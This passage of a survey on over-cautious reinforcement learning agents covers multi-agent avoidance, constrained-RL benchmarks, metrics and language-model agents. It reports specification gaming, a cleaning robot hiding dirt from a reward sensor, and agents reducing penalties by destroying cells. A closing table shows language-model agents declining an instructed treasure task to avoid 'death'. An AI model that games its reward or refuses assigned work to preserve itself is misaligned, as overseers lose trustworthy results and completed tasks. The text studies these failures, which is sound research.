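Blanket avoidance also assumes that doing nothing is harmless. Leike and colleagues warn against treating inaction as the standard of safety when it leads to a bad result. In CityLearn, for example, an agent that never charged the battery would leave the building without stored electricity during a power cut.

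Blocking an action is easiest when the agent has no good use for it. In Space Invaders, Saunders and colleagues blocked the agent from shooting its own defensive barriers, and its performance did not suffer. A player could in theory shoot a slit in a barrier and fire through it from behind, but their agent did not seem to do this. The same ban might have made a better player perform worse.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested an action that never serves the real goal. A cleaning robot can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. The reward comes from a sensor that does not detect dirt under a rug, while the true score counts only dirt that reaches the bin. The baseline agent covered two of the four pieces of dirt and delivered none. Osei then trained an agent with a penalty of 2 for each piece it covered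 and for carrying undelivered dirt at the end. Covering a piece raises the sensor's count by 1, so the penalty outweighed the gain. The new agent covered nothing and delivered two pieces, raising the true score from 0 to 2 out of 4.

Besides the penalty, the new agent had 800 training games instead of 500 and demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch. In an earlier version, newer experience gradually replaced the demonstrations in the agent's memory, and its true score then fell back towards the baseline. The penalty removed the reason to hide dirt, but the agent apparently still needed examples to learn what to do instead. Osei tested only one room layout. Osei describes the final policy as free of abandoned dirt, but the agent had a total cost of 1 without covering anything, which means it picked up a third piece and never delivered it.

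## 1998 to 2025: when other players make an action look dangerous

Water on a grid stays equally deadly throughout training, but other players change as they learn. When several agents learn together, each one evaluates its actions against the others' current behavior. Early in training, the others act almost at random, which can make a good action look terrible.

### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, showed the problem in a game where two agents, A and B, each choose once from three actions. They choose at the same time, and both receive the same payoff. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calculates the average payoffs for a partner that picks each action a third of the time.

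| | B: first | B: second | B: third | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: first | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| A: second | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.67 |
| A: third | 0 | 6 | 5 | +3.67 |
| B's average | −6.33 | −5.67 | +1.67 | |

The best result, 11, requires both agents to pick their first action. But with a partner that picks at random, A's first action averages (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33, while its third averages (0 + 6 + 5)/3 = 3.67 and never scores below zero. B's third action also has the highest average, so both agents drop their first. This is called *relative overgeneralisation*, in which a team learner prefers an action that does tolerably well with any partner to a better one that needs the partner's cooperation.

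Unlike the mistaken estimate left by the hot stove effect, the estimates here can be exactly right, but they describe what the action is worth with an unskilled partner. If B picked its first action with probability *p* and divided the rest evenly between the other two, A's first action would be worth 11*p* − 15(1 − *p*) and its third would be worth 5.5(1 − *p*). The first would be better only once *p* passed 65 per cent, and B has a similar reason to wait for A.

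In Claus and Boutilier's experiment, the agents first settled on their third actions, for a payoff of 5. B then found that its second action gave 6 as long as A kept to its third. After B switched, A found that its own second action gave 7, and both agents stayed with their second actions. From then on, an agent that tried its first action would get −30 unless the other did the same at the same moment. A's second action had looked even worse than its first at the start, but the agents reached it because each switch along the way raised the payoff, and no series of such switches leads to the payoff of 11.

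A beginner agent in Pommerman faces much the same obstacle on its own. The value of laying a bomb depends on the agent's own later moves, just as the value of A's first action depends on what B does.

Claus and Boutilier compared agents that ignored their partner with agents that learned the payoff of every pair of actions and counted how often the partner chose each action. The better-informed agents did not do much better. They still weighted each payoff by the partner's past behaviour, so an agent could know that a payoff of 11 was available and still avoid the action that leads to it.

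Claus and Boutilier found that some optimism helped. They tested it in a second game, with two equally good pairs of actions worth 10, a safe pair worth 2, and a penalty for mixing actions from the two good pairs. Against a random partner, a penalty of more than 8 points makes the safe action look best. Agents that judged each action only by its best possible payoff did badly because they couldn't agree on which good pair to aim for. Agents that gave equal weight to the best possible and the expected payoff ended up at a good pair.

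The same mix would not be enough at the start of the climbing game, where A's third action would still score higher than its first, 4.83 to 2.33. For the first action to score higher, the best possible payoff would need more than two thirds of the weight.

Neural networks still do poorly in the climbing game. In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, methods were tested in 50 runs each and got stuck, even when the critic could use information from both agents. *QSIM* (2026) also uses the game as a test and notes that many algorithms settle for safer choices.

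### How one agent's caution spreads to its partner

Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *UneVEn*, worked out when a penalty puts agents off in a hunting game. Two agents stand next to their prey, and each can move left, move right or try to catch it. The team gains *r* if both try and loses *p* if only one does. Let π be the probability that the partner tries. Leaving later rewards aside, trying is worth π*r* − (1 − π)*p*. Moving away is worth −π*p*, because the partner may try alone. So trying is better only if

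π*r* > (1 − 2π)*p*.

A partner that picks its actions at random tries to catch the prey a third of the time, and the agent then learns to catch the prey only if the penalty is smaller than the reward. If the partner tries three times in seven, the penalty can be up to three times the reward. If it tries more than half the time, the agent learns to catch the prey however large the penalty is. But if early failures have led the partner to try only a tenth of the time, any penalty above an eighth of the reward makes the agent avoid trying.

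An agent that stops trying the action therefore makes it more dangerous for its partner, which then has good reason to stop too. The same happens in the climbing game, where B can get at most 6 instead of 11 if A keeps playing its safe third action.

Gupta and colleagues also built a larger hunting game, with eight agents and three prey, in which a catch earned 1 point and required at least three agents to try at the same moment. They compared several methods that estimate the value of each agent's actions and combine the estimates into a value for the team. The simplest, VDN, adds the estimates. QMIX combines them more flexibly, but still assumes that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. Neither can fully represent the value of an action that is good with partners' help and bad without it.

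Both methods learned the game when there was no penalty. With a penalty of 0.004 per failed attempt, VDN still learned it but QMIX did not. At 0.008, less than one per cent of the reward for a catch, both failed, as did newer methods designed to avoid their limitation. Agents could fail many times in this game because a failure did not end it and an agent could attempt a catch even when alone with the prey.

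Gupta and colleagues' own method, UneVEn, solved the game at every penalty they trained it on, up to 0.016. It lets agents practise on easier versions of the task. Before each game, the program draws several sets of reward weights close to the real ones, some with a smaller penalty. The network predicts how often each rewarded or penalised event will follow an action, so the program can calculate the action's value under any set of weights. Suppose a catch earns 1 and an attempt leads, on average, to 0.3 catches and 0.6 failures. The attempt is worth −0.3 if the penalty is 1, but +0.18 if the penalty is 0.2.

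During exploration, the agents often act on whichever version has the highest estimated value. They therefore attempt more catches, π rises, and attempts become worthwhile under the real penalty too. A variant that learned about the easier versions but always acted on the real one failed at the higher penalties. UneVEn is limited in practice because the designer must be able to write the reward as a weighted sum of known events.

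The resulting avoidance was selective. Gupta and colleagues trained agents with a penalty of 0.004 and tested them without further training at much larger penalties. Estimated failed attempts fell from 1.75 per game at a penalty of 0.2 to about 1.2 at a penalty of 1. These estimates assume that the agents still caught all three prey.

### StarCraft units that lose points when they are hurt

Researchers often test team learners on small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, in which each agent controls one unit and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. The usual reward counts only damage to the enemy and enemy deaths. Gupta and colleagues also subtracted points when the team's own units were damaged or killed. A penalty weight of 0.5 made these losses count half as much as the enemy's, and a weight of 1.0 made them count equally.

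In *CURO*, Shi, Liu and Peng (2022) later repeated the test at 1.0 on four maps and added their own remedy. The table gives results for both papers.

| Method | Weight 0.5, Gupta and colleagues | Weight 1.0, Gupta and colleagues | Weight 1.0, Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | almost 100% wins | failed on many maps | – |
| QMIX | almost 100% wins | failed on many maps | learned nothing useful |
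| QTRAN | – | failed on many maps | – |
| WQMIX | – | failed on many maps | 100% wins on one map, nothing useful on three |
| QPLEX | – | failed on many maps | learned nothing useful |
| UneVEn | matched VDN and QMIX | beat the others on every map tested | – |
| CURO with QMIX | – | – | nearly 100% wins on all four maps |

Some of the maps on which VDN and QMIX failed are easy with the usual reward. Doubling the weight on damage taken may matter so much because it can make the net reward for fighting negative. Suppose an untrained team takes 1.5 points of damage for every point it deals. At a weight of 0.5, its net reward per point dealt is 1 − 0.75 = +0.25. At 1.0, it is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the team does better by avoiding the enemy than by fighting. The win rates alone do not show whether the failed teams kept away or just fought badly.

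CURO does not penalize early mistakes, much as Huynh and colleagues did in Pommerman. The team first trains without the penalty until it stops improving, then continues under the full penalty with the same network and the stored record of its earlier games. A team that meets the penalty for the first time gets many bad results, which can quickly overwrite what it has learned, and the stored games help prevent this. When Shi and colleagues left them out, training became less stable. The method works only if the designer can identify the penalty and reduce it.

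The trained team took less damage than a QMIX team trained without any penalty, and it still won nearly every battle. Once this team knew how to fight, the penalty that had stopped other teams from learning made the team safer with almost no loss of competence.

The problem can also affect methods that don't estimate action values. Shi and colleagues also trained teams of agents in which each agent controlled part of a simulated robot, and they multiplied the penalty for moving backwards by 30 or 100. HATRPO, a policy-gradient method, performed much worse on some robots, and training first with a smaller penalty improved its results on all four robots tested.

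Agents may avoid cooperation even in newer test environments. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) confirms an earlier finding that agents tend to take a non-cooperative option whenever one is available.

### When a tight collision limit stops the team

Du, Gou and Cai point out in *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (2025) that a penalty for collisions competes with the reward for the task, so even the policy with the highest total reward may be unsafe. Some designers instead set a limit on the team's unsafe behavior. In *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024), Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues found that a tight limit can prevent the team from learning the task.

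In the main test by Aydeniz and colleagues, simulated rovers had to observe points of interest together without colliding. One version had six rovers, required at least two to observe a point at the same time, and set the cost limit at 2. The worst-performing agents could not meet the limit, so their multipliers, the penalties per unit of cost, grew without bound. With the step size of 0.05 used in the test, a cost that stayed at 10 would raise the multiplier by 0.4 per update, or by 400 after a thousand updates, when the reward for the task would hardly matter.

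These agents also received a bonus for keeping their policies random, and the random movements probably caused more collisions, which raised the multiplier. In two other games, constrained agents that explored too little early in training learned to stay still, which avoided collisions but failed the task.

Aydeniz and colleagues' fix, E2C, rewards an agent for seeing something new instead of for acting unpredictably. In the rover game, the bonus is 1 divided by the number of times the agent has made a similar observation in the current game. A rover that stood still for 80 steps, with nothing moving around it, would earn 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/80, or about 5 points, while one that saw something new at every step would earn 80. Other bonuses aside, standing still becomes much less attractive, and a rover can earn the bonus without bumping into anything.

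In rover games with six to ten rovers and looser limits, E2C teams earned about as much reward as unconstrained teams, with about half the cost. In the test with a limit of 2, constrained agents without any exploration bonus had a slightly lower cost than E2C agents but did much worse at the task. The safety gain therefore seems to come from the limit, while the exploration bonus reduces the resulting loss in task performance.

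Aydeniz and colleagues also compared one limit for the whole team with separate limits for each rover that added up to the same total. The shared limit worked better as the number of rovers grew.

### A survival game with almost no kills

Agents may also avoid an action because the reward makes it a bad choice. Fanti (2023), in *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, put two agents in a room with healing items and a safe zone that gradually shrank to nothing. Each agent could hit the other with a short-range weapon. Fanti trained agents for 10 million steps in each of four variants:

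| Reward | Game ends when | Kills |
|---|---|---|
| +1 per step alive | both agents are dead | below one per game, but clearly more than in the other variants |
| +1 per step alive, −1 per step dead | one agent is left | almost none late in training |
| Same, with boxes in the room | one agent is left | close to none |
| Same, with boxes, +100 for a kill and −100 for dying | one agent is left | close to none, rising slowly |

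In the second variant, kills almost vanished because the agents learned to avoid an action that reduced their reward. A kill ended the game, so the killer stopped receiving its 1 point per step. If both agents could have survived for another 50 steps, an immediate kill would have lost the killer about 50 points, before discounting, and gained it nothing. The reward was therefore a mistake if the aim was to make the agents fight. Fanti had intended this variant to be more competitive than the first, in which the killer could keep collecting points.

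The agents still attacked constantly when nobody was in range, but almost stopped when an opponent came close. Counting attacks would not have revealed this change.

The fourth variant is harder to judge, but the risk of losing the fight is a better explanation than Fanti's, which is that the bonus for a kill was too small compared with the reward for staying alive. With Fanti's discount of 0.99, even an endless series of +1 rewards is worth only 100 points, so a certain kill would be at least as good as surviving for ever. But kills were not certain. If peaceful survival is worth 60 points, attacking is the better choice only for an agent that wins more than 80 per cent of its fights, since 100 × 0.8 − 100 × 0.2 = 60. These agents also moved clumsily and often strayed outside the safe zone, so few of them could have been that likely to win.

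### The teammate that only hides

Fanti also trained teams of two who shared a reward. In the first three team variants, one member often died early by standing outside the safe zone while the other lived on. The team kept earning points as long as one member survived, so the early death carried no direct penalty. Fanti suggests that the shared reward made training more tolerant of sloppy teammates.

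A shared reward can reinforce hiding in the same way. Suppose a skilled Pommerman agent wins 60 per cent of its games while its partner hides in a corner. If the partner joins in, the two get caught in each other's blasts and win only 50 per cent, so hiding is the partner's best choice for now. With practice the pair might win 80 per cent, but a partner that hides gets no practice. This is an example of the *lazy-teammate problem*, in which an agent learns to leave the work to others because it shares the team's reward whether or not it helps.

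The problem can persist even when joining in already helps a little. Most of the variation in the agent's reward comes from what the other players do. If joining in raises its win rate from 60 to 62 per cent, the agent needs nearly 5,000 games where it joins in, and as many where it doesn't, to distinguish the improvement clearly from chance.

Both Pommerman remedies for unearned rewards have drawbacks. Shelke and colleagues credited agents only for their own kills, so an agent earned nothing for helping by blocking an escape route. Meisheri and colleagues removed the partner, so the agent could not practice teamwork with one.

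### Hawks, doves and who pays for caution

Even when two agents start with equal chances, one may end up doing all the avoiding. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, trained two DQN agents to cross a 64 by 64 grid. Each agent started at one edge and had to reach the opposite edge. It received a reward for arriving, a large penalty for a collision or for leaving the grid on the wrong side, and a small penalty for each step. In one layout the agents approached each other head-on, and in the other their paths crossed at right angles.

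The agent that found the reward first learned to go straight to its goal, while the other learned to step aside in the first layout and wait in the second. Reddi and Vinnicombe had expected both agents to share the burden of avoiding a collision. The result resembles the game of Hawks and Doves, a biological model of contests between aggressive and peaceful animals.

Reddi and Vinnicombe give the order of the payoffs but no scores. Going straight past an agent that yields is best, yielding is slightly worse, and a collision is far worse. When the hawk goes straight and the dove yields, neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. The dove isn't over-cautious, since going straight would make it collide with the hawk. Its yielding keeps both agents safe, but it gets the slightly lower payoff.

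The hawk depends on this caution. Suppose an agent gains 10 points for going straight and 8 for yielding, but loses 50 in a collision. If the other agent yields with probability *y*, going straight earns an average of 10*y* − 50(1 − *y*) points, which is more than 8 only when *y* is above about 97 per cent. So when an agent yields almost every time, others score more by never yielding. The arrangement also depends on which agents meet, because two hawks from different training runs would collide.

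Opponents can exploit caution in a similar way. If a Pommerman agent never lays bombs, its opponents can approach it without risk and choose when to attack. However, opponents that tend to blow themselves up may never take advantage of this.

But opponents can also exploit an agent that takes too many risks. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) describes agents for Generals.io, a strategy game about capturing land and building armies. Without extra rewards, the agent soon focused on gathering an army and attacking, which experienced players could fend off. The designers added a reward for gaining more land, troops and castles than the opponent, in a form that leaves the best policy unchanged. The agent then built up an advantage first and avoided unnecessary risks. It won 71.9 per cent of its games against the version trained without this reward.

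## 2019 to 2026: measuring over-caution against the baseline and the safety gain

The Generals.io agent's designers counted wins, so they could tell that caution had helped. Many safety experiments focus on accidents instead, and researchers can't tell from an accident count alone whether an agent has learned to handle a dangerous action or has stopped using it.

### Two ways to a low self-kill rate

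Gao and colleagues give an agent's chance of killing itself during a game as 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵏ, where *x* is the risk of killing itself with each bomb and *k* is the number of bombs it lays. The agent can lower this chance by escaping better, which reduces *x*, or by laying fewer bombs, which reduces *k*.

The table compares four hypothetical Pommerman agents under assumed win rates. If an agent survives, it wins 60 per cent of the games in which it lays six bombs, 10 per cent of those in which it lays one, and none if it lays no bombs. The other games it survives are draws.

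| Agent | Bombs per game, if it survives | Risk per bomb | Self-kills | Wins | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6 | 5% | 26.5% | 44.1% | 29.4% |
| Skilled | 6 | 1% | 5.9% | 56.5% | 37.7% |
| Timid | 1 | 5% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 85.5% |
| Never bombs | 0 | unknown | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A ranking by self-kills would put the skilled agent third, even though the timid agent escapes no better than the baseline and the agent that never bombs may not be able to escape at all. Reliably distinguishing self-kill rates of 5.9 and 5.0 per cent would take about 11,000 games per agent, whereas the difference in wins shows up within a few dozen.

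Dividing self-kills by the number of bombs laid gives the risk per bomb. The baseline sometimes dies before laying all six bombs, so it lays about 5,300 in 1,000 games. It kills itself 265 times, a risk of 5 per cent. The skilled agent lays about 5,850 and kills itself 59 times, a risk of 1 per cent. The timid agent lays 1,000 and kills itself 50 times, a risk of 5 per cent.

This calculation is unreliable for an agent that rarely uses the action. An agent that has laid 30 bombs without killing itself could still have a 10 per cent risk of doing so with each bomb, since at that risk it would survive all 30 about 4 per cent of the time. If it has laid none, the rate is undefined. A tester can still start such an agent on top of a fresh bomb and see whether it escapes.

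Risk per use also falls when an agent chooses easier situations. In the earlier example, an agent that skips the dangerous situations cuts its average risk from 0.136 to 0.02. This selectivity is useful, but it is a different ability from escaping. Testing every agent on the same positions separates the two abilities.

### What to report

An experiment on cautious agents should therefore report several things besides accidents:

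- How often the agent uses the action in test positions where it is safe and useful, and how often in positions where it is a trap. Only the first figure separates class-level from selective avoidance.
- Exposure and risk per use, as separate figures.
- Wins, draws and losses, also separately. SimpleAgent with a filter did better or worse than its bomb-free version depending on what a draw was worth.
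- Return as a share of the baseline agent's return, and harm as a share of the cost limit. An agent with a poor return that uses little of its allowance may have room to act more.
- The results of an agent that does nothing.

Counting how often agents take an action can reveal differences that their rewards don't show. In Osei's cleaning game, the baseline robot and the constrained robot both earned 23 points from the flawed dirt sensor. The constrained robot was better, but this was clear only from how often each robot hid dirt under the rug and how much dirt reached the bin.

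### Plotting return against cost

Most of these comparisons can be shown on one graph, with each agent's average cost on the horizontal axis and its average return on the vertical axis. The baseline usually lies towards the upper right and the do-nothing agent towards the lower left, and the cost limit is a vertical line. An agent that lies higher and further left than another is better on both measures. If it lies higher but further right, somebody has to decide how much harm the extra return is worth.

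A straight line from the do-nothing agent to the baseline gives another useful comparison. A designer can reach any point on this line without further training by using a weighted coin toss before each game to decide whether the agent plays like the baseline or does nothing. If the baseline in the example above played 19 per cent of its games and sat out the rest, it would kill itself in 5.0 per cent of all its games and win 8.3 per cent. The timid agent wins 9.5 per cent at the same self-kill rate, which is only slightly better than the coin-toss method, while the skilled agent is far above the line.

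When doing nothing scores zero on both cost and return, a quick test for over-caution is to compare an agent's cost per point of return with the baseline's. This ratio is the same everywhere on the line between doing nothing and the baseline, so if an agent's total cost has fallen but its ratio has not, it has become safer only by doing less.

### Safety Gym: ranking agents by return and cost

According to its release page, OpenAI built *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks, to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while they train. The robots move to a goal, press buttons or push a box. Eighteen environments contain hazards and nine do not.

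Ray and colleagues measured three things: the return of the trained agent, its cost above a limit of 25 per episode, and its average cost per step over the whole of training. They divided each figure by the result of PPO trained without any regard to cost. The averages over all 18 hazardous environments were:

| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
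| PPO, unconstrained | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

Ray and colleagues proposed ranking every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps to it, so CPO ranks below both Lagrangian methods despite its higher return. Among agents that keep to the limit, one beats another if it is at least as good on both return and cost rate and better on at least one of them. Neither Lagrangian method beats the other, because the version based on TRPO, an older relative of PPO, has the higher return and the PPO version has the lower cost rate.

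The PPO version kept 24 per cent of the return and 24.5 per cent of the cost rate. If standing still had zero return and zero cost, that would put it almost exactly on the coin-toss line. The comparison is rough because the return is for the finished agent, while the cost rate also includes its early mistakes.

Cost above the limit is a poor measure of over-caution, since agents with costs of 25 and 0 both score zero on it. Return is a better indicator. On the tasks with a four-legged robot, unconstrained PPO learned to walk and reach its goals, while the PPO version with a multiplier had an average return of 0.0. A robot that stood still would have had the same return, because the reward comes from making progress on the task. The nine environments without hazards help to explain such a failure by showing whether an algorithm can do the task when there is nothing to avoid. Tests of language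 models use harmless requests for a similar purpose.

### SafeLife: when a penalty buys no safety

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a game that measures unintended damage. The agent moves around a grid of cells that live and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life, and earns points for creating or removing certain patterns. Fragile green patterns nearby do not affect the reward. The damage score compares the final state of the green cells with the state they would have reached if the agent had never acted.

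Wainwright and Eckersley point out that "doing nothing" needs a careful definition. If a driver's actions are compared with what would happen if the driver stopped acting now, the least disruptive choice may be to let go of the steering wheel.

They trained PPO agents with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state, except the goals and the agent's own cell. The table gives the results for removing patterns, averaged over 100 levels that each agent played ten times. Some boards were static at the start, and others contained "spawners" that keep producing new cells at random.

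| Penalty per cell | Still boards: task completed | Damage | Boards with spawners: task completed | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2.0 | 0.53 | 0.10 | – | – |

On still boards, the penalty taught the agents to avoid some damage without simply doing less of the task. At a penalty of 1.0, the agent completed 0.70 of the task, while choosing at random between the unpenalised agent and inaction would complete about 0.53 for the same damage. On boards with spawners, the figures were 0.29 and 0.27, so nearly all the safety gain there came from doing less of the task.

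The penalty was badly suited to those boards, because random growth triggered it whatever the agent did. At 0.5, the agent still completed most of the task, but it also reduced the penalty by destroying the randomly growing cells, which brought the board closer to its starting state. Disturbance of those cells rose from 0.09 to 0.91, an increase that would not have shown up in a score for green cells alone.

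In a third kind of level, the agent only had to reach an exit. Without a penalty, it succeeded 64 per cent of the time. A penalty of 0.1 reduced this to 6.7 per cent, and a penalty of 0.2 reduced it to 3.4 per cent. Damage rose from 0.62 without a penalty to 0.65 and 0.75 respectively. The penalised agents spent about twice as long in each level, which probably gave them more time to do damage.

### HASARD: the same limit at different prices

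*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) moved the comparison to the 3D shooter Doom, where the agent sees only a picture of the scene ahead. It compared unconstrained PPO with several methods that take cost into account. PPOLag uses the slow Lagrange multiplier described earlier, and PPOPID adjusts the multiplier more responsively. The table shows reward and cost as a share of PPO's on the easiest level of each task, calculated from averages over five training runs.

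| Task | PPOLag: reward kept | PPOLag: cost left | PPOPID: reward kept | PPOPID: cost left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver weapons without overloading | 78% | 48% | 93% | 46% |
| Collect items and avoid lava | 82% | 30% | 88% | 29% |
| Collect medicine and avoid poison | 72% | 10% | 75% | 9% |
| Shoot targets and spare bystanders | 37% | 14% | 55% | 12% |
| Descend a cave without a bad fall | 60% | 9% | 95% | 9% |
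| Blow up barrels without hurting anyone | 72% | 39% | 89% | 37% |

PPOPID earned more reward than PPOLag and caused slightly less harm on all six tasks. In the cave, PPOLag lost 40 per cent of the reward and PPOPID only 5 per cent for almost the same reduction in harm, so most of PPOLag's loss there was avoidable. In the task with bystanders, even PPOPID lost 45 per cent, and nobody has shown how much of that a better method could recover.

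The barrel task is the closest to Pommerman. The agent earns a point for each barrel it blows up, and a blast can hurt the agent, kill wandering creatures or set off other barrels. Cost is the number of creatures killed plus 0.04 for each health point the agent loses. Tomilin and colleagues also trained agents with fixed penalties on this task:

| Penalty per unit of cost | Barrels | Cost | Cost per barrel |
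|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35.27 | 13.25 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 27.93 | 10.28 | 0.37 |
| 1.0 | 18.39 | 6.37 | 0.35 |
| 2.0 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The heaviest penalty reduced total harm by 98 per cent, mainly because the agent blew up 98 per cent fewer barrels. The harm per barrel hardly changed.

In the main comparison, by contrast, PPOPID blew up nearly as many barrels as unconstrained PPO (26.5 against 29.7) at a much lower cost per barrel (0.20 against 0.48). It must have chosen its barrels better, kept a safer distance, or both. The fixed-penalty experiment and the main comparison gave different totals for the same penalty, so it is safer to compare agents only within the same experiment.

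Measurements of over-caution also depend on when training stops. Maps of the agent's movements in the medicine task show PPOPID exploring at random, then collecting greedily, then hardly moving, and finally collecting well at low cost. A researcher who stopped training in the third phase would have reported an over-cautious agent and missed its recovery.

On the hardest level of that task, an agent trained there from the start earned 6.65 points with a cost of 3.89. Another agent, with the same amount of training spread over the three levels from easy to hard, earned 18.82 points with a cost of 4.90, so a higher score was possible on that level.

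Tomilin and colleagues also tested rules under which any violation ended the game or wiped out much of the agent's progress. Under these rules, PPOLag blew up 0.03 barrels per game, compared with 3.73 for unconstrained PPO. Caution raised the score in the cave, where PPOLag climbed all the way down and earned 194.4 points, while PPO jumped and earned only 38.4 because the fall ended the game.

### Scores that an idle agent can't win

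Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, compared safe-learning methods on eight simulated robot tasks, again with unconstrained PPO as the reference. They reported how often each method kept its cost below 25 and how often it had the highest reward among the methods that did. No method was best across all the tasks. An idle robot could do well on the first measure, but it would rarely have the highest reward unless the other methods broke the limit.

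*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) combines task success and safety in a "safe goal count", which counts a goal only if the agent reached it within the cost limit. An idle agent scores zero. The paper also reports the plain goal count. Both figures are necessary because a low safe count can come from an agent that reaches many goals but exceeds the cost limit, or from an over-cautious agent that reaches few.

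The training problem can be set up to rule out idleness. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that, with at least a chosen probability, the agent reaches its target without entering an unsafe area. Subject to that requirement, the agent should minimise a running cost such as energy use. They warn that an agent that minimises cost with too little feedback about the target may stay near its starting point, which would fail the requirement.

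### Opponents with the same weakness

In a competitive game, wins depend on the opponent as well as the agent. If two Pommerman agents train against each other and both stop placing bombs, their results look balanced even though neither can attack.

Singh (2026), in *Territory Paint Wars*, found that an even score between two agents can hide a loss of skill. The agents walk on a 10 by 10 grid and claim the tiles they step on. They can also lock a tile so that the opponent can't take it back, and whoever holds more tiles after 250 steps wins. Singh trained two PPO agents against each other and tested one of them against an opponent that moved at random. After 8,000 training games, the agent won 73.5 per cent of its test games. After 12,000, it won only 21.6 per cent. Throughout this decline, its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50 per cent.

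The two agents had adapted to each other's habits and could no longer play against anyone else. Agents cannot harm themselves in this game, so the result is evidence about measurement rather than over-caution.

To fix this, Singh replaced the partner with the random player in 20 per cent of training games. Over ten training runs, the agent then won an average of 77.1 per cent of its tests, ranging from 55.7 to 93.9 per cent. But the agent had now trained against the same random player it was tested against, so the result doesn't show how well it would do against an unfamiliar opponent. The earlier collapse to 21.6 per cent comes from a single run.

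For Pommerman, a useful set of test opponents would include a motionless one, which can't give wins away by killing itself, and a skilled attacker, which can punish hiding. It should also include a careful player like CautiousAgent, which was much harder to beat than SimpleAgent. The tester should keep at least one opponent out of training.

### Where losing an action hurts most

An agent can play almost every move well and still be unable to win if it gets the few important moves wrong. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, studied this by training game-playing agents with some actions unavailable. In each affected situation, a program removed one legal action before the agent chose from the rest.

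Kujur estimates the loss by adding up, over the affected situations,

ρ(*h*) × [*Q*(*h*, best action) − *Q*(*h*, action left)],

where ρ(*h*) is the probability that the agent reaches situation *h*, and *Q* is the value of an action there. Losing an action therefore matters only in situations that the agent actually reaches and where the replacement is clearly worse.

A hypothetical Pommerman agent never places bombs. It starts every game behind wooden walls, where not bombing lowers its score by 0.3 points. In a quarter of its games it also corners an opponent, where not bombing lowers its score by another 0.6. In all other positions, walking is as good as bombing. The agent therefore loses an average of 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.45 points per game, all from two kinds of position. If these account for 2 of its 200 moves, it still chooses the best action 99 per cent of the time.

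Kujur's poker experiments only partly support the idea. In Kuhn poker, a small game where the agent faces six situations, removing an action in one well-chosen situation lowered the average result from −0.02 to −0.21. Removing one at random had no measurable effect. But extending the targeted removal to four situations lowered the result only to −0.28, and extending it to all six lowered it to −0.98. The losses evidently aren't additive, and Kujur acknowledges that the formula ignores how one removal changes the value of later choices.

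In the larger game of Leduc poker, an agent with all its actions averaged +0.05. A program that had learned which actions to remove lowered the agent's average to −2.32, while random removal in the same number of situations lowered it to −1.03. Kujur attributes the difference to the choice of situations. However, both programs affected about 65 situations, and in related runs the agent met only a little over 70, so the choice of which action to remove in each situation was probably at least as important.

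The contrast is clearest in a chase on a 5 by 5 grid, where the agent had to reach a goal before a predator caught it. With all its actions, the agent averaged +0.70. When Kujur removed the move "up" everywhere, the agent found other routes and averaged +0.71. When the program removed whichever move would hurt most at each position, the average fell to −0.58.

An agent can thus lose a whole action class without performing worse if it has a good substitute. A Pommerman agent rarely has a substitute for placing a bomb, although it can sometimes kick an opponent's. Test positions should therefore come from the moments when placing a bomb makes the most difference, such as when the agent is walled in at the start or an opponent is cornered, with extra weight for those that arise often.

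## 2025 to 2026: language-model agents that refuse useful steps

The game agents described so far learned to avoid an action by playing, but a language-model agent can avoid one from its first move because its training text already included a great deal about danger. Its designers describe the situation in words and list the available actions or software tools, and the model replies with its choice. It can also refuse a step by writing that it won't take it.

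### A treasure behind poison

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language-model agents in a grid world modelled on Sugarscape, a simulation of creatures that compete for food. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stand still, and it died if it ran out. In one test, the agent's instructions were to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. The path was clear in the safe version, while the prompt for the dangerous version added that the agent had to cross a poison area and would die soon after stepping on it.

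| Model | Followed the instruction, safe | Followed it, poison | Progress, safe | Progress, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33.3% | 14.0 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33.3% | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 33.3% | 14.0 | 1.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33.3% | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83.3% | 13.8 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 14.0 | 6.7 |
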